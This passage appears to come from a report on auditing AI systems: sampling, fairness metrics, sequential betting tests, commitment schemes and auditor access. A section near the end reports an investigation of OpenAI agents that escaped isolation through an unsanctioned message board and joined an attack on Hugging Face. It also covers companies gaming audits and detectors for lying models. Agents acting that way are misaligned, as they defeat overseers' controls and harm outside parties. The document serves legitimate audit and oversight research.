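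The numerical conventions transfer less well. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept that the true rate is below 5%. This matches the zero-failure calculation, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 4.6%. But the example concerns company controls, such as a manager's approval of a payment, and a payment without recorded approval may still be correct. Every wrong rejection by the screener harms someone, so an auditor should not copy the 5% tolerance without a separate reason.

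Weekly changes to a system make sampling harder still, because a sample of 60 spread over a year contains only about one case from each version. If one version wrongly rejected everybody, there would be about a 31% chance that the sample included no cases from that week. The year's average error rate could also stay below 5%, because one week is only 2% of the year. To support the 5% claim for every version, the auditor would need about 53 of each week's 385 applications, or roughly 2,800 a year. Auditors can reduce the work by grouping versions that behave alike, but they need evidence that they do.

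### Guessing which group an applicant belongs to

Stratified sampling and fairness metrics both require each applicant's group, which employers often don't record. Some auditors infer it. First names can suggest sex, and surnames and addresses can suggest ethnicity. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on the two:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

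Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 60% to group B. Suppose also that three in every 10,000 members of group A live in the applicant's area, compared with one in every 10,000 members of group B. The relative chances are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B, so the applicant has a one-in-three chance of belonging to B. The method assumes that, within a group, surname and area are unrelated.

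Random mistakes in these labels hide disparities. Suppose the screener selects 30% of group A and 21% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. If the groups are equally large and the method mislabels 20% of each, the apparent rates are

labelled A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 21% = 28.2%

labelled B: 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 30% = 22.8%.

The apparent ratio is 0.81, which passes the employer's benchmark. If group B makes up only 10% of applicants, most people labelled B belong to A, and the apparent ratio rises to 0.92.

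Inferred labels can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the screener penalises names typical of group B, selecting 18% of the group's members with such names and 33% of those without, who make up a fifth of the group. The true rate for group B is still 21%, but the method labels those without such names as A. With equal groups and the same 20% of group A mislabelled, the apparent ratio is 0.67. Addresses create a similar risk if the screener takes commuting distance into account.

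If the groups were equal in size and the errors random, the auditor could recover the true gap by dividing the apparent one by 0.6. In the example with penalised names, that correction would give a gap of 17 points when the true gap is 9. A safer approach is to ask a random subsample of applicants for their group and compare their answers with the inferred labels, separately for selected and rejected applicants. Some people will not answer, so the auditor should also report the range of ratios possible given the missing answers.

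## What changes when the auditor checks many groups or looks at the results more than once?

Once the auditor knows or has estimated each applicant's group, they could test twenty groups instead of two, or rerun the test every month as applications arrive. A 5% false-alarm rate would then not apply to the audit as a whole, because it is the rate for a single test run once.

### Many groups

Suppose a screener treats 20 groups identically and the auditor tests each one for unequal treatment at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

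Checking many groups also biases the impact ratio downward, because the auditor compares every group with whichever group has the highest selection rate in the sample. If the tool selects 30% of every group and the auditor draws 200 people from each of 20 groups, chance alone will typically push the highest rate to about 36% and the lowest to about 24%. The lowest impact ratio will then be about two thirds, although the true ratio is 1 for every group. Naming the comparison group before drawing the sample removes this bias.

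The simplest way to limit false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error limit by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the auditor tests each at 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the tests are related. The stricter limit requires a larger sample. If the tool selects 30% of the top group, the auditor needs about 4,550 people per group instead of 2,110 to detect a true ratio of 0.70 with 80% power.

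Testing fewer groups avoids this drawback but can miss a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 40% of younger men and older women, and 20% of older men and younger women. If the four groups are equally large, it selects 30% of men, women, younger applicants and older applicants, so an audit that tests sex and age separately finds no disparity.

### Flagging groups and certifying them

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because an unlucky sample of women under 25 also distorts the results for women. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for the overlap with the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the audit's own data:

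1. The auditor calculates each group's disparity, such as the difference between its error rate and the average.
2. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audited cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates every disparity.
3. The auditor scales the changes for group size and records the largest one.
4. After about 500 repeats, the auditor finds the value that 95% of those largest changes stay below, and converts it into a margin of error for each group.

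The margins come from the largest error in any group, so in large samples they all hold at once about 95% of the time. The auditor can then certify every group whose disparity is within the tolerance after allowing for the margin.

Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups with a problem, the false discovery rate, or the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the groups by p-value, from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a 10% limit, the thresholds are 0.5% for the first p-value, 1% for the second, 1.5% for the third, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that group and all those before it. Cherian and Candès argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a closer look, but a regulator who plans to fine the employer should use the stricter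 standard.

They applied both methods to COMPAS, the reoffending tool in the ProPublica dispute, using records of 6,781 defendants and about 50 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. These included nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the problem was concentrated in the young, a pattern that an audit of race alone would have missed. They also certified with 90% confidence that precision, the share of high-risk ratings that were right, was at least 1.9 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. They flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for precision at least 5 points below average.

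These guarantees come with wider margins of error for small groups. In the basic version of the method, the margin grows with the inverse square of a group's share of the sample, so a group that makes up 5% gets a margin 100 times as wide as one that makes up 50%. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the calculation, which reduces the factor of 100 in this example to about three, as long as the groups are above a chosen size, such as 1% of the sample. The rescaling also somewhat widens the margins for the largest groups.

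Certification also needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified 15% of the groups that deserved it when it had 100 cases and 71% when it had 1,600. In another, it certified only 6% with 1,600 cases. The error rate can also exceed its limit in small samples. In one simulation with a 10% limit, the method issued a false certificate 17% of the time with 400 cases.

### Looking more than once

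Checking the results repeatedly as data arrives raises the chance of a false alarm, even with a single comparison. Suppose the auditor runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data arrives, and stops at the first significant result. If the tool is fair, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%. Someone who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true claim eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

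Researchers who run medical trials often fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each one. With five looks, a level of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. This works if the auditor stops after five, but a regulator may ask for another check, or the vendor may release a new model.

### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm limit however often the auditor looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one as a game in which the auditor bets against the claim that the tool selects both groups at the same rate:

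1. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Before seeing the results for the next pair of applicants, one drawn at random from each group, the auditor stakes a fraction of the money on group A doing better.
3. If the tool passes only the applicant from group A, the auditor wins the stake. If it passes only the one from group B, the auditor loses the stake. Otherwise nothing changes.
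4. The auditor declares a violation if the money ever reaches 20 units.

With a stake of λ, each pair multiplies the money by 1 + λ(D_A − D_B), where D is again 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. If the selection rates are equal, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If more than 5% of auditors reached 20 units and stopped there, their money alone would bring the average above 1 unit, which is impossible in a fair game.

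In the earlier two-group example, the tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B.

| Result for the pair | Chance | Money with a stake of 0.2 | Money with a stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 0.50 × 0.62 = 31% | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| Only B passes | 0.50 × 0.38 = 19% | × 0.8 | × 0.5 |
| Both or neither pass | 50% | No change | No change |

With a stake of 0.2, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.31 × ln 1.2 + 0.19 × ln 0.8 = 0.0141 per pair, so reaching 20 units takes about ln 20 / 0.0141 ≈ 210 pairs on average. With a stake of 0.5, even though the tool favours group A, the auditor usually goes broke because one win and one loss leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the money. The best constant stake is 0.24, with which the auditor reaches 20 units in about 206 pairs on average.

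A real auditor doesn't know the selection rates, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each pair, using the results so far. They limit the stake to half the money and allow negative stakes, which are bets on group B. The guarantee holds as long as the auditor sets each stake before seeing that pair's result.

Betting lets the auditor stop at any time, but it can require more pairs than a fixed-size test. With a stake of 0.2, roughly one audit in five would need more than 300 pairs to detect the gap, whereas a fixed-size test in the same direction has an 80% chance of detecting it with about 210. However, betting also lets the auditor add cases and test again after a narrow miss, which would not be valid with a fixed-size test.

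Chugg and colleagues compared the methods on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the error limit with each batch fixed this when the data were stable, but usually took longer than betting to detect an unfair model. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, betting still detected the change. An auditor of the screener could therefore keep betting through the September model change, but declaring a violation in November would not show when the problem began.

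If the audit's budget runs out first, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor finish by drawing one random number between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 20, and declaring a violation if the result is no more than the betting money. An auditor with 10 units of betting money would declare a violation half the time. This is statistically valid, but a company could reasonably object to a verdict that depended on a random number.

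### Betting on many groups at once

An auditor who watches 20 groups over time can get false alarms both from checking many groups and from looking repeatedly. The simple correction is to run a separate game for each group and raise the target from 20 units to 20 / 0.05 = 400. Because the money grows by a roughly steady percentage, this only doubles the average wait, from about 210 pairs to about 420 in the example.

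Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study faster ways to combine the games. The auditor can average the money across groups, or multiply the amounts together, and stop when the result reaches 20. Multiplying works well when many groups have a problem, because modest winnings compound quickly. When only one group has a problem, losses in the other games can outweigh its winnings. They therefore recommend putting half the money on each method.

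In their simulation with 250 groups and a 1% error limit, multiplying detected a problem within about 50 steps when 75% of the groups had one. When very few groups had a problem, multiplying still hadn't detected it after 1,000 steps. The half-and-half test performed nearly as well as the best method in both cases.

These combined tests show that at least one group has a problem but do not identify which. Multiplying is safe only if the groups' results are independent. An auditor who compares women, older applicants and disabled applicants with the same sample of men should use the average or the 400-unit target, because a sample of men who happened to do unusually well would raise the winnings in all three games.

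### Systems near the tolerance

Stopping early saves the most when the answer is obvious. To test the employer's 0.80 benchmark, the auditor can replace D_A − D_B in the bet with 0.8 × D_A − D_B, which averages zero or less for any tool that meets the benchmark. The example tool's ratio is 0.76, far from 1 but close to 0.80, so showing that its selection rates are unequal takes about 210 pairs, while showing that its ratio is below 0.80 takes about 6,000, even with the best constant stake.

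The auditor can test for compliance by reversing the bet. If the tool selects 30% of both groups and the stake is 0.2, the auditor can clear the tool after about 575 pairs on average.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how much harder borderline audits are. Their auditor sends a model one case at a time to test whether the gap between men and women exceeds 5 percentage points. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a gap below it, and stops when one fits clearly better. The verdict is inconclusive if the auditor reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of cases first. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the researchers ran each audit 20 times.

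| Metric | True gap (points) | Average queries | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 8.2 | 2,492 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

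A fixed-size test that used all the available queries, up to 4,000, reached the right verdict at least 95% of the time for each of these models. Stopping early saved about 95% of the queries in the easiest case but made verdicts much less accurate in the hard ones. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also don't guarantee their method's error rates, because they borrowed the stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test. An auditor who expects a dispute would be safer using a betting-based test.

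More detailed outputs sometimes reduced the number of queries needed. When the auditor could see the model's raw scores before it converted them to probabilities, detecting the 9.2-point gap took 708 queries instead of 2,349. The same access brought no consistent benefit for true positive rates. These audits also test for a gap in scores, which is not the same as a gap in decisions.

Sequential testing can also bring only a modest reduction in sampling on hiring data. *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, applied sequential tests of the four-fifths rule to data from New York employers. The tests caught every violation, but with several groups they sampled 66% of the data on average before clearing a fair tool.

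### Searching for a weak spot

Auditors often choose each test case based on the last result. For example, they may ask more chemistry questions after a model gets one wrong. Cases chosen this way cannot show the overall failure rate, so Zhou and colleagues instead use them to test whether the model meets a minimum success rate in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The groups can be topics or types of input as well as groups of people.

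The auditor again starts with 1 unit and bets against whichever group looks weakest. Suppose the minimum success rate is 85% and the auditor suspects that one group's true rate is 60%. Each failure in that group multiplies the money by 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67, and each success multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. If the true rate is 60%, the money reaches 20 units after about 16 cases on average.

The researchers tested this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using simulated right and wrong answers. An auditor who already knew where the model was weak could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 questions. An auditor who had to find the weak areas from the answers needed more questions, but still did much better than one who spread the questions evenly across subjects.

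They also audited a system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, above the audit's 83% minimum. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and fell below the minimum in 11 of them. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing these figures.

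Passing such an audit takes longer than failing it. The auditor sets in advance the maximum number of cases to use in searching for a weak spot, which was 40 in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test with a 5% error limit has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass before all those cases are used, because the auditor might still find a failure. A pass shows only that this search found nothing. In the GPQA experiments, the auditor who spread questions evenly often passed models that had a weakness.

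### Choosing the next query to save effort

Active auditing uses earlier answers to choose the queries that will reduce uncertainty the most. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. Its metric is the gap between two groups in how often the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

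The auditor begins with a small sample balanced between the groups, then trains two small models to imitate the answers received so far. One model is trained to show the largest fairness gap those answers allow, and the other the smallest. The true gap should lie between their two gaps. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, retrains them, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

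| Audited model | Target error | Queries with active choice | Queries with stratified random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

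The savings are largest when the auditor wants a precise answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, active choice did worse than random sampling over roughly the first 100 queries. The query counts are the number of queries needed for the average error over 20 runs to fall below the target. The researchers could measure that error because they knew the true gap. An auditor in the field wouldn't know it and would have to rely on the range between the two imitations.

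That range isn't guaranteed to contain the true gap. It did so more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs much more from the small models that imitate it. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a practical guide in such cases.

When an auditor chooses cases adaptively, based on earlier results, the audit needs its own statistical guarantee because those cases are not a random sample. Suppose a screener treats two groups equally on 90% of résumés, but on the borderline 10% it selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The overall gap is 2 percentage points, but an auditor who queries only borderline résumés will see a gap of 20 points. The usual confidence interval would be narrow but wrong for the overall gap. Weighting corrects this if every case had a known chance of being queried. It is simpler to use adaptive queries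 to find a suspected problem and then measure it on a fresh random sample.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, take a more theoretical approach to the largest selection-rate gap among any number of groups. Their auditor learns how the model's decisions differ between members of different groups, without reconstructing the whole model. They prove limits on how many queries the auditor needs, which depend on how complex those differences can be. One version still works if the company falsifies some answers to hide a gap, as long as each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false.

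### Fixing the analysis in advance

Statistical corrections cover only the tests that the auditor reports. Suppose the auditor tries four metrics, three ways of grouping applicants and two time periods, for 24 analyses in total. If the analyses were independent, a fair tool would have a 71% chance of failing at least one at the 5% level. Readers who saw only a failed test would have no reason to doubt the result.

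A company can exploit the same freedom to pass an audit. One income model in the study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues had a gap of 0.4 points in selection rates and 32 points in true positive rates. With a tolerance of 5 points, it passes on selection rates but fails on true positive rates. Hartmann and colleagues warn that companies may audit only the metrics on which they perform well.

The main safeguard is for the auditor to register the analysis by lodging a dated plan with someone outside the company before seeing any results. The plan specifies the metric used for the verdict, the groups, the correction for multiple tests, the stopping rule and, for a betting test, the formula for the stakes. If the plan must stay confidential during the audit, the auditor can publish a hash of it and reveal the text later. The auditor can still investigate surprises, but should report them as leads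 to test on new data.

Registration doesn't help if the company already knows which metric favours it. An employer that monitors its own screener could propose selection rates because it has seen that the true positive rates look worse. This is another reason to choose the metric based on the harm at issue.

A company could also commission several audits and publish only the best. If a tool is exactly at the tolerance and each compliance test has a 5% chance of passing it, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five independent audits will pass it. To prevent this, the company has to register every audit before it begins and publish every result, including those of audits it stops early.

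## How is the sample kept independent of the company, and what access does that take?

Random sampling protects an audit's finding only if the company cannot fit the tool, or its answers, to the cases the auditor will check. Suppose an auditor will pass a résumé-screening tool if none of 299 summaries contains an invented criminal conviction. If the company finishes the tool before anyone chooses the résumés, a tool that invents convictions in 1% of summaries has a 5% chance of passing. If the company knows the résumés and can still change the tool, the 5% figure no longer applies, even if the auditor chose the résumés at random.

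In an experiment in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026), a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy on data known beforehand but scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A cryptographic proof of the audit score would still have been valid, because the model did get those cases right. European rules forbid companies to interfere with the sample, but outsiders cannot tell from the rules alone whether a company obeyed them.

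### Commit first, then draw

Luck and colleagues recommend that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws any test cases. The company doesn't know which cases to prepare for when it commits, and any later change to the model would break the match with the commitment. The company then proves how the committed model scored on the sample, without revealing the model.

They prove that, with this order, a pass on the sample supports a claim about the whole population the auditor draws from. For example, an auditor may want to pass models that are wrong on at most 5% of cases and fail those that are wrong on more than 9%. With 10,000 cases and a cut-off of 7%, their formula puts the chance of either mistake below 0.1%. The formula is cautious because it has to work for any error rate. A standard calculation for these particular rates shows that about 2,000 cases would be enough.

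Published methods often don't specify whether the company must fix its evidence before the audit sample is selected. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several did not specify when the company sees the audit data, or suggested using public datasets. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking how a company trained a model, requires the company to fix its evidence before the protocol selects the parts to check.

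For the screener, the employer should commit to the log as well as the model. The employer cannot change the decisions that applicants have already received, but it could change its record of them. Committing to each day's entries at the end of the day would leave little time to alter them.

A commitment covers only one version of a model. Couteau and colleagues point out that changing the model or the rule for judging its answers creates a new claim, which needs a new certificate.

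### Public randomness or the auditor's own

If the auditor draws the sample with a private random number generator, the company cannot predict which cases will be chosen. But Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) note in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that third parties cannot recheck such a draw. They have to trust that the auditor, whom the company may be paying, did not pick convenient cases.

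Public randomness removes the need for that trust. Couteau and colleagues suggest using a future lottery result. Before the draw, the parties fix the model, the audit's rules and the formula for turning the winning numbers into a sample. After the draw, anyone can work out which cases the auditor should have checked. A company is unlikely to rig the lottery to influence the sample, because anyone able to do so would have more profitable uses for that ability.

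Karamuk and colleagues built a faster version, called NoCherry, for auditing private records:

1. The company hashes every record and registers the list of hashes with several independently run servers.
2. A public "beacon", which a network of organisations runs jointly, issues a new random value every three seconds. A value that does not yet exist when the company registers its list determines the sample.
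3. The company reveals the selected records and keeps the rest private.
4. Anyone can recalculate the selection and check that the revealed records match their hashes. If the company fails to reveal a selected record, it fails the audit.

The selection is trustworthy if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the beacon's operators collude to control the beacon. The method takes little computing time, and committing to 100,000 records took a laptop 0.2 seconds. But the researchers have tested the system only on local servers and have not reported results from real audits.

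A random sample is much better at finding widespread problems than isolated ones. If the auditor checks 100 of 1,000 records, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is over 99% when 50 are bad, 65% when 10 are bad, and 10% when only one is bad.

These odds are for a single draw. If a company could make five draws and publish only the best, its chance of hiding ten bad records would rise from 35% to 88%. NoCherry therefore requires the company and the audit's users to agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one registration under that name. After the draw, the users check what every required server registered, so the company can't quietly abandon a bad result. Because this check is strict, a genuine technical failure at one server can also fail the audit.

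Public draws suit records that already exist. They are riskier when the auditor sends live test cases, because the company learns the cases when everyone else does and might recognise them. An auditor can keep the cases secret and still let others check the draw later. Before the lottery, the auditor publishes a hash of a secret number. The auditor then draws the sample by combining that number with the lottery result, which prevents the company from predicting the sample and the auditor from choosing it. The auditor reveals the secret number once the tests are over.

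Some secrecy is necessary even when the sample is public. Couteau and colleagues warn that if the company reports its own results for the sample and the auditor spot-checks a few, the company must not learn which results will be checked until it has sent them.

### Fresh cases

An audit usually reveals its test cases to the company, which can then use them in developing its next model. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public test set or reuses one that the company has largely learned. Keeping part of the set secret may not protect the audit. In some of their experiments, knowing a small fraction of the audit data in advance was enough to undermine the result.

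Reusing a sample is safer while the model stays the same. Several auditors can then share one set of the company's results, as in the interactive proofs that Couteau and colleagues describe. When the company releases a new model, the auditors need a new sample.

Fresh cases can be expensive. If it costs $10 to judge whether an applicant is qualified, 400 new cases for each monthly release would cost $48,000 a year. To avoid this cost, an employer can ask the vendor for fewer releases or limit its claim to the versions an auditor has tested.

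### Checking the list against outside records

Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor cannot tell from a sample of the committed records whether the company left any records out. To check, the auditor still has to trace cases from an outside source, such as a job board's record of the applications it forwarded.

Suppose the committed log shows that the screener selected 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,400 of 10,000 women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. If the employer left out 300 women whom the screener rejected, the true ratio is 0.78. An auditor who picks 100 women's applications at random from the job board and looks for them in the log has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

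### The answers that ordinary users receive

A company that has committed to a model may still run another one for its customers, or treat the auditor's requests differently. The auditor therefore needs evidence from ordinary use. Biswas and colleagues trust only the answers that auditors collect themselves, because outsiders cannot verify what a company reports about its own system. They also assume that a company cannot tell auditors' queries from those of regular users. That assumption is unreliable if an auditor sends 500 similar résumés from one address in an hour.

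For the screener, the auditor can submit test applications through the form applicants use. The auditor can also ask a random sample of real applicants what decision they received, then run their résumés through the committed model. If 2% of real decisions differ from the committed model's, 149 comparisons give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. Random variation in the model's answers would also cause some differences.

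### How much access does an auditor need?

Companies often refuse auditors' frequent requests to see inside a model. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps compared with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns to perform an audit task from the information it receives. They varied access, the number of queries and the probe's size together on three tasks.

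| | Fairness gaps | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the company report the model's real answer? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 replies from each model |
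| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the raw score behind a prediction, or the probabilities a language model assigned to its words. Further levels added the activity of the model's hidden layers, one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

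For fairness gaps, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. This is probably because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. An auditor who wants a more precise impact ratio for the screener should therefore ask for more applications before asking to see the model's internals.

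Access mattered most for detecting altered answers. Goyal and colleagues measured the probability that the probe rated a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With predictions alone, this probability stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retained information about the real query that later layers had lost. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit.

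Some auditors can detect altered answers without access to hidden layers. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the committed model, and a comparison with ordinary users' results can reveal a discrepancy. The results above come from a probe used without either kind of evidence.

For lies, one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. The layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for a lack of access:

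| Replies available | Score without hidden layers | Score with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

How much access helped also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the score was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, so a legal minimum level of access based on one model could be too low for another.

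The lie detectors worked much less well on new kinds of lie. The researchers trained them on replies from models told to deceive, then tested them on other situations, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, it fell to about 0.5 on two models. More training data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor who reports a lie detector's accuracy should therefore say which kinds of lie it covers.

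The study has limits as a guide to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the fairness audits used at most 100 queries, far fewer than an audit of the screener needs. The researchers also trained their fairness probe on more than a thousand models whose true gaps they knew, which a real auditor could not do. Some of their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so a typical run would look worse. A better method might also achieve more with the same access, so the results do not prove that any level of access is insufficient.

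### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object, with some reason, that access can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only ordinary access to a model's answers worked out some of its internal characteristics, extracted training data or trained a cheaper imitation, and deeper access could expose more.

A company could give auditors only the access they need to test a particular claim. Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power, which auditors and companies could use to negotiate. For example, a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. That would be a reasonable substitute when auditors are measuring a fairness gap, but a poor one when they are looking for altered answers, because extra queries didn't help there without deeper access. If auditors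 are testing for lies, the company could reveal one hidden layer and keep the others private with little loss to the audit.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also protect trade secrets, although they still require a lot of computation for large models. Random sampling reduces exposure too, since a company might reveal only 10% of its records. The revealed records may still be sensitive, and Karamuk and colleagues say that audits need separate rules for handling them.

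For personal data, Biswas and colleagues propose that organisations such as hospitals and employers each query the model with their own records and share only totals, such as how many women it selected. But some participants may side with the company. In one experiment without safeguards, two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones could make a model with a gap of 23 percentage points look fair.

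Their safeguard gives less weight to auditors whose totals are inconsistent from round to round. With it, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The safeguard was less reliable for models close to the tolerance, because a small error could change the verdict. The researchers assumed that dishonest auditors did not coordinate, which may be optimistic if the same company pays them.

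### Investigating a breach from inside the company

Some audits need information that a company will share only on its own premises, as did the investigation of the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. The investigators describe it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three researchers came from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

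The researchers had six days on site to answer seven agreed questions, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one of them, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded other important questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

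OpenAI also controlled the evidence, since the researchers could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Records chosen this way can show what happened in those cases but not how common it was. After the researchers reported this limitation, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, covering agents that had used the main message board.

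The researchers then checked the new list against another source, the message board. They picked 100 of its messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check could not cover messages exchanged elsewhere, which the researchers believe were a small minority.

They could not query the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. They could therefore study what the agents had done but not test how the model would behave in other circumstances.

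The records were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did find other errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. A model from another company would have avoided this particular conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process its confidential records.

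OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers had not seen it beforehand, and verifying it was outside their scope. OpenAI says the researchers' work informed its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been separate.

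METR took no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models worth about $400,000. The researchers say OpenAI's redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

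## What happened when New York City fixed the metric and left the sampling open?

New York City law requires employers to have their hiring tools audited but gives auditors no right of access to the tools or their records. When enforcement began in July 2023, the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. City officials specified which ratios auditors must calculate but gave them wide freedom to choose which applicants to include.

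### What the city requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests a tool for disparate impact. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

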